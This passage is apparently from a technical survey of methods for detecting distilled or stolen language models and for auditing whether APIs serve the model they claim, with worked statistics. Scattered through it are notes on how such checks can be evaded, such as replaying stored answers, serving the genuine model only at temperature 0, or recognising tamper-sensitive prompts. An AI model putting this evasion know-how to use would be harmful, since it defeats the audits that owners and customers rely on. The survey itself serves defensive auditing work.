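Anthropic lists the September signals for all the campaigns together and does not say which signals exposed Alibaba. Anthropic made the attributions itself, based largely on records that outsiders cannot check. Lichtenberg's (2026) article in *Fortune* presents the February claims as accusations.

The closest thing to a variance test in either account applies to the prompts. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The warning sign is too little variation across accounts, which a detector would miss if it checked each account separately. Suppose ordinary customers spread their requests evenly over 64 kinds of task, which gives an entropy of 6 bits. A group of accounts that sends 90% of its requests for one kind of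 task, and spreads the rest evenly over the others, has an entropy of only about 1.1 bits. But a legitimate business may also send one template thousands of times, so the provider needs other evidence, such as shared payment methods. Anthropic gives no false-positive rates for its classifiers in either account.

Some copying produces no unusual prompts. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi replayed its own customers' conversations through Claude, in more than 400,000 requests from over 1,500 accounts, and that Moonshot forwarded customer requests to Claude live and saved the answers. Because these prompts come from real customers, they vary as much as ordinary prompts do. Anthropic also alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from companies that had logged other people's exchanges with Claude. A buyer of transcripts doesn't have to query the original model, and if it doesn't, the original's owner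 can only examine the buyer's finished model.

### Errors that copies share

How a thief copies a model determines what the copy inherits. A thief who has the weights can prune them (delete the less important ones) or fine-tune them (train them further), and most of the original model will remain. A student model trained on the original's answers has its own weights and inherits only the behaviour those answers convey.

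The owner of a classifier can test for either kind of copy by checking whether a suspect model makes the same distinctive mistakes. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model predict the wrong label. Researchers call it "conferrable" if copies of the model also mislabel it but independently trained models don't. The owner can keep a set of conferrable examples as a fingerprint and count how often the suspect model gives the same wrong labels.

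The difficulty is choosing how large to make the change. If it barely crosses the boundary between two labels, a little fine-tuning can move the boundary and destroy the fingerprint. If it goes too far, independent models will make the same mistake. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, derive limits for this choice. Their method, AnaFP, starts with an image x that the model classifies confidently, finds the smallest change δ that alters the label, and multiplies it by a factor τ, so that the fingerprint is x + τδ. The factor must satisfy

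1 + 2ε/(c‖δ‖) < τ < m/(2L‖δ‖)

Here ε is the largest change that copying makes to any of the model's label scores, and c is how steeply the difference between the original model's label scores changes at the boundary. For independent models, m is the smallest margin by which the correct label's score exceeds the others, and L is the highest rate at which their scores change.

If ‖δ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5, c = 2, m = 8 and L = 2, then τ must lie between 1.5 and 2. If the copying changes the scores three times as much, so that ε = 1.5, the lower limit rises to 2.5 and no value of τ works. This may explain why students are harder to recognise than fine-tuned copies, since students learn their scores from scratch.

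Nobody can measure ε, m or L over every possible model, so Yang and colleagues estimated them from six copies and six independent models. They also relaxed the limits because the strictest estimates left no usable fingerprints.

The table gives AUROC for distinguishing different kinds of copies from independent models. All the models are image classifiers. The universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a model's predictions when added to many images.

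| Fingerprint | Pruned | Fine-tuned | Distilled | Pruned, then distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.756 | 0.689 |
| Universal perturbation | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.679 | 0.625 |

AnaFP's overall AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.957, but only a sixth of the copies in that test were distilled. On those, its AUROC was 0.756, even though Yang and colleagues had used distilled models to prepare the fingerprints. This means that about one time in four, a random independent model looks more like a copy than a random distilled copy does.

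### The shape of a language model's outputs

A language model's final layer leaves a far more precise mark. The model multiplies a hidden vector h, which has d numbers, by a matrix W with one row for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary. The results, z = Wh, are the logits, the model's raw scores. Their covariance is

Cov(z) = W Cov(h) Wᵀ

and its rank, the number of independent directions in which the logits can vary, is at most d. If h is a single number and W has the entries 1, 2 and −3, the logits are always h, 2h and −3h, so three scores vary along only one line. One 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 128,256 tokens and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers. In at least 120,064 directions, the variance of its logits is therefore exactly zero. An API that returns log-probabilities in place of logits shifts every score by the same amount, and an investigator can remove the shift by subtracting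 the mean.

This constraint is easy to fake, because about d outputs reveal the permitted directions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a second constraint that is much harder to fake. Nearly all current language models put the hidden vector on a sphere by normalising it to a fixed length before multiplying it by W. The model then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional equivalent of an ellipse, and every output lies on that surface.

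Suppose a model normalises a two-entry vector to length 1, and its final layer then multiplies the first entry by 3 and the second by 1. The vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes the output (1.8, 0.8). An investigator can check the output by dividing its entries by 3 and 1, which gives a vector of length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. If another model's multipliers are 2 and 1.5, dividing the same output by them gives (0.9, 0.53), whose length is about 1.05, so the output did not come from that model.

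Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models and an earlier checkpoint of one of them. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the permitted directions of the others, so that the models differed only in their ellipses. The outputs were always several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to any other, even when the alternative was the neighbouring checkpoint. They needed only a single set of next-token probabilities to identify the source.

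A forger without the weights would have to infer the ellipse from the model's outputs. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would take about 33.6 million samples, cost over $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, and need thousands of years of computing with current methods. The running time is extrapolated from much smaller cases, and a faster algorithm may exist.

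The same precision makes the ellipse useless for recognising a student. Its shape depends on W and the scaling and offset values in the last normalisation step. A student has its own values for all of these, and may have a different vocabulary and hidden vector length. Training on the teacher's answers teaches the student to choose similar words, which it can do with a completely different final layer. If a thief has the weights and changes only earlier layers, the ellipse stays the same, but altering the final layer changes it. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) describes a related signature, based on the order in which a model ranks its tokens, that changes just as easily.

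The check also requires the ellipse, which the owner knows, and log-probabilities for many tokens, which few commercial APIs provide. The owner cannot use it to test a rival API that returns only text.

### Recognising a known model from text

Text alone can identify a model if the investigator already has examples from it. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) ask a model to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at this. For most of the word pairs examined in the paper, the two words had similar probabilities at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps one word was clearly more probable, so the sequence reflects the model's biases more than random sampling.

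FLIPS converts each sequence into 57 statistics, including 31 from a standard set of randomness tests, and trains a classifier on about 300 sequences from each known model. Richardeau and colleagues tested it on 237 instances of 25 open models. The instances differed in temperature (which controls how random the answers are), quantisation or hidden instructions. FLIPS identified the right instance 60% of the time from 8 queries, 77% from 32 and 83% from 64. The task was harder when repeated answers varied more. With 32 queries, accuracy was 97.7% at a temperature of 0.4 and 71.5% at 1.0.

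FLIPS was much worse at detecting instances missing from its collection. When Richardeau and colleagues held back a tenth of the instances, FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from them, and only 23% of its flags were correct. The main reason is that most unseen instances closely resembled one in the collection. In 91% of cases, FLIPS matched the unseen instance with one that differed in a single respect, such as the hidden instructions. When every unseen instance differed from the known ones in at least two respects, the AUROC for detecting them rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

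FLIPS is a poor test for theft because a rival's new model will usually be missing from the collection. Even if FLIPS correctly reports that the model is unseen, the model could be either independent or a copy. Its designers built FLIPS for regulators who want to know whether a provider still runs the configuration they audited.

### Models derived from the owner's weights

A lineage test checks whether two models are more alike than unrelated models would be, so it has to tolerate small differences. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic et al., 2025) does this with text alone. It observes that a fine-tuned model's output distribution often stays close to its parent's, and tests whether a suspect model is close enough to a proposed parent to rule out coincidence.

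*Witness Overlap* (2026) includes a new trial of this method on 176 models. The method recognised 146 of 160 true parent–child pairs and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, so 99.3% of its positive results were correct. That figure depends on how common true pairs are. If only one pair in 1,000 were related, about 69% of positive results would be correct at the same error rates. The 69% figure is a rough estimate because the false-positive rate is based on a single error.

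An owner who recorded the order of the training data can also use it to detect theft, because language models remember examples they saw late in training better than early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether the probabilities that a suspect model gives to the owner's training texts correlate with the order in which the owner used them. If the owner shuffled the texts at random, any such correlation in an independently trained model would be due to chance, whatever the texts contain. Among more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong at most about once in 100 million tries.

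These trials used models that nobody had disguised. *Stemma* (2026), another black-box lineage test, explicitly assumes that providers may know the general method but do not detect or filter its queries, although a thief has an obvious reason to try. More importantly for the campaigns against Claude, all three tests check for descent from the owner's model, and their success with fine-tuned descendants does not show that they would detect a student model that started from other weights.

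### Students trained on the owner's answers

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that distillation makes a student model's answers harder, though not impossible, to tell apart from its teacher's. But two models can also resemble each other because they learned from similar public texts, so a test for distillation needs a baseline for how similar an independent model would be to the teacher.

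Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, estimate this by training "shadow models" that imitate both possibilities:

1. Train 50 models on the teacher's written reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same set of questions.
2. Run every model over the teacher's reasoning and record how well it predicts each token. One version of the test uses the probability of the teacher's token, another uses the entropy of the model's predictions, and a third checks whether the model's favourite token matches the teacher's.
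3. For each question i, fit a normal distribution to the values from each group, and compare how well the two distributions explain the suspect's value gᵢ:

   λᵢ = log [p(gᵢ | distilled) / p(gᵢ | independent)]

4. Add up λᵢ over all the questions and rank the total against those of the independent models.

Suppose that on one question the distilled models have a mean entropy of 0.4 and the independent ones 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A suspect with an entropy of 0.4 gets λ = 0.2²/(2 × 0.2²) = 0.5, which is weak evidence of distillation.

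The evidence is strong only when added up over many questions. With a Qwen model as the teacher and small Llama models as students, the AUROC for a single question was 0.67 using token probabilities or entropy and 0.64 using matching tokens. For the total over 500 questions, it was 1.000 with all three measures. An AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to two normal distributions about 0.63 standard deviations apart. If the questions were independent, adding up 500 of them would multiply the gap by 500 but the standard deviation by only √500, leaving the groups about 14 standard deviations apart. Real questions are not fully independent, but the groups could be much closer than this and still be easy to separate.

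The perfect score still comes from a favourable experiment. Chen and Du assume that the auditor has questions the suspect trained on, and that the suspect was trained in the same way as the shadow models. An owner with logs of the thief's queries might satisfy the first assumption, but would rarely satisfy the second. Training 100 shadow models would also be very expensive at commercial scale. In addition, the independent models were trained on reference answers, not on reasoning. A model distilled from a different teacher might also predict this teacher's reasoning unusually well, and Chen and Du report no test of that case.

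The entropy result also doesn't show that students have narrower output distributions than their teachers, because it compared students with other small models. In principle, a student that learned perfectly from randomly sampled answers would reproduce the teacher's distribution, with the same entropy. The student's distribution can be narrower if the thief samples answers at a low temperature or discards unusual ones. For example, if the teacher chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.84 and 0.16, so the student learns a distribution with an entropy of 0.62 bits. Training on carefully selected human answers could also produce low entropy, so low entropy alone is poor evidence of copying.

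*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) compares models less directly. Some language models send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The method trains one such model to imitate the teacher's text and another to imitate the suspect's, then compares which experts the two imitations use. It correctly classified every case in a black-box test with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and versions of one small model, OLMoE-1B-7B, as the suspects. The test covered only one pair of teacher and student architectures, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would flag an independent model of another kind.

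### Marking the answers in advance

An owner can make copying easier to prove by watermarking the model's answers. A secret key influences which tokens the model draws, without changing the average probability of any token. A student model trained on these answers can pick up a faint trace of those choices. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a new way to find this trace in a suspect model's answers, and reports that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026.

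The detector passes text through a small model belonging to the owner and computes the gradient, the change to that model's parameters that would make the text more probable. It does this for the suspect's answers, the teacher's answers with the real key, and the teacher's answers with many decoy keys that the owner never used in public. If the suspect learned from the watermarked answers, its gradient should point in nearly the same direction as the real key's.

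Most of the variation in these gradients is unrelated to the key, because all the texts cover similar tasks in similar language. Chang and colleagues therefore find the 100 directions in which gradients from clean models vary most, and remove them. For example, suppose the gradient is (10, 1) for both the suspect and the real key, and (10, −1) for a decoy. The suspect's cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is 1 with the real key and 0.98 with the decoy. Removing the first coordinate lowers the similarity with the decoy to −1 and leaves the similarity with the real key at 1.

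The final step ranks the real key among M decoys:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1)

If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is just another random key and is equally likely to have any rank. Ranking it against decoys therefore controls the false-positive rate without assuming anything about how similar independent models are. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 decoys.

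Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models that had learned mathematical reasoning from a single teacher model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier detector, which looks directly for the tokens the watermark favours, detected 29% and 1.3% respectively.

Detection still worked after quantisation, pruning and further training by reinforcement learning. Continued training on clean text weakened it, because the student's answers drifted away from the teacher's, but an investigator with the weights could still find the trace easily. A negative result applies only to the subject the owner tested, because a student that learned only mathematics from the teacher may show no trace in its answers about law.

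## Ordinary causes of variation in API outputs

An API's answers vary even when the provider serves the advertised model, so a customer who suspects a substitution can't just check whether the answers match those of a trusted copy. Part of this variation is random, and the rest depends on the provider's settings, hardware and updates.

### Settings, arithmetic and updates

A language model gives each candidate token i a logit zᵢ, and the software converts the logits into probabilities:

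pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit. Another setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Two providers with different defaults for these settings will therefore produce different mixes of answers from the same weights.

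The logits also fluctuate, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 1001. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order, so one customer's logits depend on how busy the server is. In models made up of many experts, other customers' tokens can also affect which experts process a given token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

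A tiny error can change a whole answer if two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose a user asks for a holiday destination at temperature 0, and the first tokens "Rome" and "Lisbon" have logits of 12.501 and 12.500. If rounding lowers the first by 0.002, the model recommends Lisbon. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer describes a different city. At temperature 1, the same error would lower Rome's chance against Lisbon by only 0.05 percentage points. Longer answers are more likely to contain such a switch. If one token in 1,000 is close enough to a tie to switch, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of changing somewhere.

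Providers also make larger changes openly. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from dozens of providers, labels many of its endpoints "fp8" or "fp4", which means that the provider uses 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Together AI announced in its public changelog that it would now send requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). But hidden instructions, which caused false alarms in the AgentProv study, can change without any announcement.

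An honest API can therefore have any of several output distributions, one for each acceptable combination of chip, software, precision and settings. An auditor who calibrates a test on one local machine treats one of these distributions as the only honest one, and collecting more data then makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the local copy refuses a borderline request 50% of the time and an honest API refuses it 52% of the time. With 200 answers from each, the gap is only 0.4 standard errors and will usually go unnoticed. With 10,000 answers from each, it is 2.8 standard errors, and a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would flag the honest provider about 80% of the time. Methods such as API-TAIL therefore have to allow for a range of legitimate settings.

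### Replaying the random draws

Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, narrows the family by removing the randomness of sampling. The provider and the auditor agree on a seed, a starting value that determines every random number the software will draw. The check then works as follows:

1. For each candidate token i, the provider draws a random number gᵢ and selects the token with the highest zᵢ + T·gᵢ. If the numbers follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, this gives every token exactly its usual probability.
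2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer to a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits for all positions in one pass.
3. The auditor adds the same random numbers and finds the token a that the trusted copy would have selected.
4. If the provider selected token b, the auditor records the gap

   δ = (zₐ + T·gₐ) − (z_b + T·g_b)

   which is zero when the two tokens match. A cap limits the influence of rare, very large gaps.
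5. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose three tokens have totals of 2.3, 2.2 and −1.0 on the trusted copy. If the provider returned the second token, a rounding error could explain the 0.1 gap from the first. The third token's gap of 3.3 would be much harder to explain that way.

The auditor sets the threshold using answers from several setups that count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues used two kinds of chip, with and without splitting the model over four chips, and generated about a million tokens per setup for each of three models. Typically more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so detection depends on the few that didn't. About 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an area under the curve above 0.999, counting only false-positive rates up to 1%. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's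 intermediate results in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The results were weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. With honest answers pooled from different chips, detecting 4-bit weights took a few thousand tokens, and the average gap could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Another setup meant to count as honest ran the model with different software, and its gaps were about as large as those from the 8-bit change. Karvonen and colleagues left this setup out of their main results for the model. That is reasonable, but it means the detection rates depend on a decision about how much deviation still counts as honest.

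DiFR is harder to fool than a test that only checks the answer's probability under the trusted copy. A provider can defeat the simpler test by serving a quantised model and adjusting the temperature until the average matches. But DiFR needs the model's weights, so customers can use it only for open models. It also needs the seed and the exact sampling procedure. At temperature 0 there are no random draws, so a customer can check answers without the provider's help, though a dishonest provider could serve the real model only at that setting. A variant that compares compressed activations detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and needs no sampling seed, but the provider has to record and send the activations.

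### Comparing an endpoint with its own past

A customer without the weights can still record an endpoint's outputs and check later outputs for changes. The customer doesn't need to model every legitimate setup, because the record already includes the endpoint's usual noise.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) do this with the logarithms of the token probabilities, which some APIs return. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and repeat. They average each candidate token's log-probabilities over the old responses and over the new ones, then average the absolute differences across tokens. If one token's average moved from −0.70 to −0.74 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, the result is (0.04 + 0.10)/2 = 0.07. They then use a shuffling test like the one described for MMD to check whether noise could explain the difference.

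On 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on algebra questions and 0.670 for one based on MMD. The method's lead over the algebra test is within the margin of error. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with the method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra test and $146 for the MMD test.

Chauvin and Le Merrer's team monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months. They flagged a change only when the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Nobody knows how many were real, so the false-positive rate is unknown. The method also requires log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned.

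### Border inputs

B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only text. It deliberately looks for near ties, where a small change to the model has the largest effect. If the logits of two tokens differ by Δ, the first has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)). A small shift in Δ changes p at a rate of p(1 − p)/T, while the variance of a single draw is p(1 − p). The squared ratio of signal to noise, per draw, is therefore

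[p(1 − p)/T]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)/T²

At an exact tie this is 1/(4T²), which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. At a temperature of 0.1 it is 25 for a tie, but only about 0.005 if the logits differ by 1. At low temperature, most prompts can't reveal a slight change to the model because the original and altered models always give the same answer.

B3IT finds these "border inputs" by sending short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one first token. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and the server's noise create enough of them. For most of the APIs, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. B3IT then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check sends those five prompts three times each, for a total of 15 requests.

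The simplest rule, raising an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers, produces many false alarms. If two tokens are exactly tied, three new answers from an unchanged model all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, which triggers a false alarm. With five independent prompts, at least one triggers a false alarm about 76% of the time. The experiments therefore used the average difference between the old and new token frequencies, which gave an AUROC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine models. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method needed $67 a year to reach an AUROC of 0.88.

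Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight such shifts, including the replacement listed in Together AI's changelog. The four-day minimum removes many chance alarms, but it would miss a substitution that lasted 53 hours, like the one at Prime Intellect.

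### Allowing small changes

An auditor may not care about every change. A regulator who has approved a chatbot might accept it running on new chips but want to know if its answers become more toxic. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) scores answers from the old and new models between 0 and 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity, and tests whether the distributions of scores differ by more than a tolerance ε.

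The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money, and a small neural network φ learns from earlier answers which scores are typical of the old model. For each prompt, with scores b from the old model and b′ from the new one, the money is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

If the models differ by no more than ε, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and stop at 20 units, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. If φ(b) − φ(b′) were always 0.3, the auditor would reach 20 units after 12 prompts with no tolerance and after 15 with ε = 0.05.

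Real differences are less regular, and the test usually needed hundreds of prompts. Without a tolerance, its false-positive rate stayed below 5%. Richter and colleagues also set the tolerance, ε, to the distance between a model and the same model with different sampling settings, so that changing those settings would not count as a difference. The test still detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks. With larger tolerances, it wrongly flagged 3 of 24 comparisons in two cases, possibly because the auditor has to estimate the true distance. The test also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, and Richter and colleagues did not design it to detect backdoors.

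### Prompts that react to tampering

A model's owner who rents servers from another company can use the weights to prepare more sensitive tests. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that produce a long vector h just before the final layer. The logits are Wh, so a change ΔW in the final weights shifts them by ΔW·h, which doubles when the length of h doubles. The owner records the 50 most likely first tokens for each prompt and treats any other first token from the server as evidence of tampering.

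Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, use entropy instead. They look for prompts with a high value of

‖∇H‖ − λH

where H is the entropy of the first token, ∇H measures how quickly it changes with the weights, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Unlike a border input, such a prompt has a steady answer now, but one that a small change to the weights would disturb.

RESF also tries to distinguish tampering from a change in temperature. Halving the temperature could change recorded probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Temperature never changes the order of the probabilities, so it could not explain a change to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

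The table covers fine-tuning, poisoning and quantisation of five models. The false-positive rates are for sampling settings no more random than the recorded ones, and the rates for ESF come from a single model.

| | ESF | RESF |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per prompt | 1 | Up to 100 |
| Detection with one prompt | 43–100% | 32–89% |
| Detection with five prompts | 99–100% | 96–100% |
| False positives with one prompt | 0% | 0.2–1.5% |
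| False positives with five prompts | 0% | 0.01–0.5% |

When the API sampled from more tokens than the owner had recorded, ESF's false-positive rate rose to 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The second figure is hard to explain, since Bai and colleagues flag a model if any prompt raises an alarm, and five independent prompts should therefore give about 45%. RESF's rate rose less, to 2.1%, when the temperature went from the recorded 0.7 to 1.0. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) points out that the sensitivity of such prompts can also help a dishonest provider recognise them.

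### What an alarm means

An alarm from any of these monitors indicates that the outputs changed, but not what changed or why. ESF flagged models with a newly planted backdoor about as often as models with harmless extra training. For one small Llama model, it flagged 98.6% of the backdoored versions and 98.2% of the harmless ones using a single prompt.

Commercial endpoints show the same ambiguity. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check and compares the first tokens of the responses with earlier ones. It raised no false alarms in controlled tests of five kinds of change, although it needed 18 checks to notice a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine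 failed. The alarm was correct, but there was no evidence of a substitution. When Chauvin and Le Merrer's team asked other providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

Having no alarm is also ambiguous, because an endpoint that has served the wrong model since before monitoring began will look stable. To detect this, an auditor needs a reference for the model the provider claims to serve.

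## Testing whether an API serves the model it claims

An auditor who has a trusted copy of a model can compare its answers with those of an API that claims to serve it. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the trusted copy gives the answer y to the prompt x, and Q(y|x) the probability that the API does. The null hypothesis is that P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every answer and every prompt in the test. The auditor collects answers from both and rejects the hypothesis if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The published tests differ mainly in what they compute from the answers, which determines how many answers they need to detect a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests.

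### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed into a general two-sample test. The MMD is large when answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The trusted copy outputs "yes" 70% of the time, and a substitute outputs it 40% of the time. Similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two from the substitute with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. Squared MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. For a fixed list of answers, squared MMD with this similarity equals the sum of the squared differences in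 each answer's probability, here 0.3² + 0.3².

The auditor has to estimate this from samples. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" three times out of four and the API once out of four. Half of the pairs within each set match, as do 6 of the 16 pairs between the sets, so the estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor pools the eight answers and considers every way to divide them into two sets of four. Of the 70 possible divisions, 34 give an estimate of at least 0.25, so the p-value is 0.49 and the audit has found no evidence of a difference. If the copy had said "yes" four times and the API "no" four times, only 2 of the 70 divisions would have given an estimate as high, for a p-value of 0.03.

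An auditor with plenty of compute can instead draw both sets from the trusted copy many times and record how large the estimate gets. Gao and colleagues did this in their main experiments because shuffling can have less statistical power.

For longer answers, the test counts the positions where two answers have the same token, because two 50-token answers are hardly ever identical and a small sample might contain no exact matches. But this method can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose one model answers "red car" or "blue sky" with equal probability, and another answers "red sky" or "blue car" with equal probability. Each word appears at each position equally often in both models, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero, even though the models never give the same answer.

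In their preprint *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao and colleagues tested the method on five Llama and Mistral models. They asked each model to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each passage. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the median power against quantised and watermarked versions was 77.4%. Power was much lower against 16-bit weights, which differ least from the 32-bit original. 8-bit weights were easier to detect in Llama 3 8B than in Llama 3.1 8B, so a test's power on one model does not reliably predict its power on another.

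The test also detected fine-tuning. It flagged Llama 3 8B more than half the time after the model had been trained for one pass over 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This supports the idea that changing a model's weights usually produces a global anomaly.

Many APIs return text without marking the tokens, so an outside auditor often has to compare characters, which weakens the test. With Llama 3.1 8B as the claimed model, the test detected 4-bit weights 100% of the time, a watermark 32% of the time and 8-bit weights only 7% of the time, hardly above the false-positive rate. It always detected a model from another family, and it detected Llama 3 8B 76% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time.

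In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as honest, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's, and no audit cost more than a dollar. (Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company saw no results before publication.) The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from the reference as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they also looked less varied, which either different sampling settings or a different model could explain.

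### What partial substitution does to the statistic

If a provider sends a share ρ of its requests to a substitute with the distribution R, customers see the mixture Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR. The MMD is the distance between two averages. In the two-answer example, each average is the pair of probabilities for "yes" and "no", and for longer text it is the list of probabilities of every token at every position. Write μ_P and μ_R for the averages of the two models. The average for the mixture is (1 − ρ)μ_P + ρμ_R, which differs from μ_P by ρ(μ_R − μ_P). Squaring the length of this difference gives

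MMD²(P,Q) = ρ² · MMD²(P,R)

With ρ = 0.1, the API in the example returns "yes" 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 67% of the time. The squared MMD is then 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018, a hundredth of the earlier 0.18.

Gretton and colleagues show that when the two distributions are the same, chance fluctuations in the estimate of squared MMD shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers. A real difference can be detected once ρ² · MMD²(P,R) exceeds some constant divided by n, so the required number of answers grows as 1/ρ². If 250 answers are enough to detect a full substitution, a 10% substitution takes roughly 25,000 and a 5% substitution roughly 100,000.

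An auditor can use fewer requests if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the claimed model almost never gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random numbers or strings and count these "tells". Suppose 30% of the substitute's answers are tells and none of the claimed model's are. If 10% of requests go to the substitute, each request has a 3% chance of producing a tell, and 99 requests give a 95% chance of at least one. If 5% go to the substitute, it takes 199 requests. Halving the substituted share therefore doubles the number of requests needed instead of quadrupling it. This advantage disappears if the claimed model also produces tells regularly, because the auditor must again detect a small shift in a noisy frequency.

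In experiments with commercial models, the test detected a 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 at a false-positive rate of 1.7%. But this average covers only pairs of models that the prompts could separate clearly.

Gretton and colleagues point out that no test with a fixed number of answers can guarantee a given power against every possible substitute. For example, a provider could store 10,000 genuine answers to a prompt and replay one at random for each request. An auditor who collects 100 answers has about a 61% chance of never getting the same stored answer twice. When that happens, the genuine model could have produced the same sample.

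### Ranking one answer among many

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a test, known as RUT, that needs only one API answer per prompt. It makes up for this with many answers from the trusted copy:

1. Send a prompt to the API once and to the trusted copy 100 times.
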